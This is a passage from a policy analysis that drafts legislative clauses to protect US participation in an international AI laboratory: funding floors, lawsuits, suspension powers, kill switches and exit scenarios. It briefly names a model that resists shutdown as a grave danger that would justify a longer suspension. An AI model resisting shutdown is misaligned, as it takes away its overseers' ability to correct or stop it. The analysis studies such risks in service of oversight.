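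The second sentence gives the task to the head of GAO, whose auditors would need access to classified facilities. A hostile executive could delay that access too, and even a timely report helps only if someone in Congress is prepared to act on it.

A court can enforce the law only if somebody has the right to sue. In its 2025 order on foreign aid, the Supreme Court suggested that intended recipients may lack that right, and the enacted NATO law gives it to nobody. A proposed joint resolution on NATO would have authorized the Senate Legal Counsel to sue, according to LegiList's summary.

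> A contractor or research institution to which this Act requires a payment may sue for it, notwithstanding the Impoundment Control Act. Either chamber of Congress may direct its lawyers to enforce the limit on withdrawal. Money in dispute remains available until 90 days after final judgment.

The last sentence keeps money from expiring during a lawsuit, as the foreign aid money did. The rest is less certain to work, because the rules on standing would still apply and a chamber led by the president's party might not vote to sue. Companies might also accept other government work instead of suing, as Gateway's contractor seems to have done.

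### Reviews that leave the law in force

An end date can become an excuse for winding a project down early, as the station's did. If the Laboratory's law expired unless Congress renewed it, opponents could end the commitment by delaying renewal. A review can instead change the technical plan without changing the commitment.

> The Under Secretary and the other members shall review the Laboratory's technical plan every two years and may revise it at any time. No revision may reduce a member's rights or the sums in this Act. This Act remains in force even if a review is late.

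Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement, to be replaced by permanent terms within five years of AGI's development or in 2045, whichever is sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had been developed. Because people may disagree about that, tying a legal deadline to it could cause a dispute at a critical time, so a fixed date is safer for a domestic law. The drawback of flexible plans is that an unenthusiastic Under Secretary could persuade the partners to accept a smaller plan, and Congress might not notice.

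### Suspending work for safety

A law that forbids a pause could force a member to keep running a dangerous model. The simplest exception would be this:

> The President may suspend American participation in the Laboratory if the President determines that continuing would endanger public safety.

A hostile president could use that sentence to suspend participation on the first day in office. The suspension would have no end date and need no evidence beyond a general statement that advanced AI is risky. Payments would stop and American staff would go home, but the limit on withdrawal would not apply because the United States would still be a member. The president could also cut off the partners while letting American engineers continue with the same model.

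A narrower clause would apply to a particular AI system and leave the rest of the project running.

> (a) The Under Secretary may immediately suspend the training or use of a named AI system for up to 30 days, and must publish within 72 hours the evidence that the system poses a specific danger.
>
> (b) During the suspension, no federal agency or contractor may train or use that system, or a system derived from it, anywhere.
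>
> (c) Payments, staffing, security and safety research must continue.
>
> (d) Only a majority of the member governments, with one vote each, may extend the suspension beyond 30 days. The Under Secretary may not suspend the same system again on the same evidence.

| Misuse | Limit in the narrower clause |
|---|---|
| Suspending the whole project | It applies to one named system |
| Citing AI risk in general | The official must publish evidence of a specific danger, with secret details going only to cleared members |
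| Continuing the work in a national project | The stop covers federal agencies and contractors everywhere |
| Starving the project during a pause | Payments and staffing continue |
| Renewing the suspension indefinitely | Five of the nine governments must agree, and a new suspension needs new evidence |

Paragraph (b) is the most useful safeguard because it would remove the benefit of suspending the partners for a president who wanted them out of the way. A president who sincerely feared a model would not object to stopping American work on it.

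The voting rule in paragraph (d) also matters because, under Forethought's proposal, votes are based on investment and the United States has 52% of them, enough to win most decisions alone. If an extension were an ordinary decision, an American president could approve it without any partner's support. Counting governments equally in votes on extensions prevents this.

Forethought would also give the leaders of every founding member access to switches that could shut down the data centres, mainly to stop the United States from seizing control after AGI arrived. A switch works faster than a vote, but any of the nine governments could misuse it. If each had an independent 5% chance a year of stopping work for political reasons, the chance of at least one such stop in a year would be 1 − 0.95^9, or 37%. Any stop made with a switch should therefore expire on the same terms as one under paragraph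 (a).

The narrower clause could also end a justified suspension too early. The Under Secretary might be right about a danger, but five governments might refuse to extend the suspension because they had invested heavily in the model. Restarting could then do irreversible harm, while a mistaken pause would mostly waste time and money. For the gravest dangers, such as a model that resists shutdown, a first period of 90 days would be reasonable even though it would give a hostile executive more time to stall the project.

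### A president orders exit

Suppose a new president takes office in January 2029, four months into the first fiscal year, and orders the United States to withdraw from the Laboratory. The agreement requires a year's notice.

| Date | What the president does | How the draft responds |
|---|---|---|
| January 22, 2029 | Sends notice to the partners and recalls American staff | The notice has no effect without an approving law, so partners may treat the United States as a member |
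| February 2029 | Tells the Energy Department to hold the Laboratory's money | The department must still commit $1 billion by March 31 |
| April 2029 | Keeps withholding it | Contractors may sue, and the money does not expire |
| January 22, 2030 | Declares the United States out | If partners accept the departure, the escrow account pays up to $1.5 billion of what it owes |

The draft protects money better than cooperation. Contractors have a reason to sue, courts are used to deciding claims for payment, and the budget office does not control the escrow. A recall of staff would be harder to undo, because even if a court ordered their return a year later, some would have taken other jobs and the Laboratory would have trained its next model without them. The agreement could also prevent an American government that left the project from taking the current model, provided the custody arrangements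 worked.

Congress could change the outcome in either direction. A president whose party controlled both chambers could ask for a law granting approval, and none of these clauses would stop a majority from passing it.

### Appropriators provide 40%

Now suppose the president is willing to stay, but appropriators give the Laboratory only 40% of the sums authorized for annual appropriations. The table compares a law that relies on annual appropriations for the whole $10 billion with the draft, which provides $1 billion a year directly. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

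| Fiscal year | Planned contribution | Provided, annual money only | Cumulative shortfall | Provided, under the draft | Cumulative shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2030 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2031 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2032 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2033 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

In 2031, for example, the draft supplies $1 billion directly and appropriators add 40% of the remaining $1.5 billion, or $0.6 billion. The direct money cuts the five-year shortfall from $6 billion to $3 billion.

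The damage could be larger than the table shows. If the partners had agreed to match American payments dollar for dollar, the Laboratory would lose $12 billion without the direct money and $6 billion with it. Paying the arrears in 2034 would not make up for a training run the Laboratory missed in 2031, because competitors would have advanced by then.

Appropriators could also use a paragraph in a later spending law to cancel any direct funding the department had not yet committed. If they did so in April 2030, after the second deadline, they could cancel up to $3 billion. An earlier deadline for the whole sum would reduce that risk, but the department would have to sign five years of computing contracts before it knew which machines it wanted. For a project that depends on rapidly changing hardware, yearly deadlines are probably worth the added risk.

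### The agency builds a national project instead

In the hardest case, nobody openly objects. The Energy Department commits the full $1 billion by March 31 to a computing centre in Tennessee, calls it the Laboratory's American site, and reports that it has met the spending minimum. Partner researchers receive accounts, but their work gets lower priority than a national model that only American officials direct.

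The definition excludes the national model because the members do not jointly direct it and cannot all use its results. But the department could argue that the building itself belongs to the Laboratory and that scheduling is ordinary management. GAO's Constellation opinion would give this argument some support, because GAO accepted that a shift in priorities was not in itself a termination.

The usual controls on moving money would not help much. The fiscal 2010 law required agencies to notify the House and Senate appropriations committees 15 days before using money directed to one activity for another. This requirement warns the committees but does not let them block the change, and an agency that claims it has not changed the activity may send no notice.

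The draft needs a test based on what the Laboratory receives.

> Spending counts towards the yearly minimum only if the Comptroller General confirms that the Laboratory received the resulting goods, services or computing time on the terms in its annual plan. Within six months, the Under Secretary shall replace any reserved computing time that the Laboratory did not receive, providing one and a half times the missing amount.

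The premium compensates partners for the falling value of computing and removes the advantage of using their share first and repaying it later. It would work best for machine time, which auditors can measure from usage records. It would be much harder for them to show that the department had given its best engineers to the national model and its least experienced ones to the Laboratory. Delivery also comes after the March deadline, so the auditors might not report their finding until a year or more after the department made its choice.

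If the department refused to comply, a congressional committee that still wanted the Laboratory could use the auditors' figures to argue for cutting the national project's funding.

### Could a binding law lock in a bad project?

Constellation also supports the case against binding laws. When Congress later agreed to a different plan, its old restrictions stayed in force because each stopgap spending law repeated them. NASA OIG, the agency's inspector general, reported that NASA was still spending about $200 million a month on the programme, parts of which neither NASA nor Congress intended to build. Some of the work was useful to later programmes, but the law kept money going to hardware that was no longer needed.

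An AI project could go wrong faster and do more harm. The Laboratory might fall behind private companies within two years and still use up money and chips for another three. One government might dominate it. Forethought tentatively favours an international project but lists bureaucracy and the concentration and abuse of power among the dangers. It wants the founders to avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

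The draft commits the United States to contribute for five years but does not specify what the Laboratory must build. Members can revise the technical plan at any time and suspend a dangerous system immediately. Constellation's restrictions, by contrast, protected particular rockets and barred NASA from starting replacements until a later appropriations law allowed it. A further clause would give Congress an orderly way to close a failed project.

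> If the Comptroller General or five member governments recommend closing the Laboratory, each chamber of Congress shall vote within 60 days on a bill to end American participation.

Congress can change its own procedures, so the law could not guarantee the vote. But a recognised way to withdraw would give an administration less excuse for ignoring the law, as NASA arguably did with Gateway.

The reply is persuasive when applied to funding, where the worst result is that up to $10 billion is spent badly. It is weaker if joining also means banning frontier training outside the project, as Forethought proposes. A mistake in that ban could give a single poorly run laboratory control of the most powerful AI, and the people harmed might have no vote in any member country. Congress should put such a ban in a separate law with a short expiry date, even if that makes the Laboratory less attractive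 to its partners.
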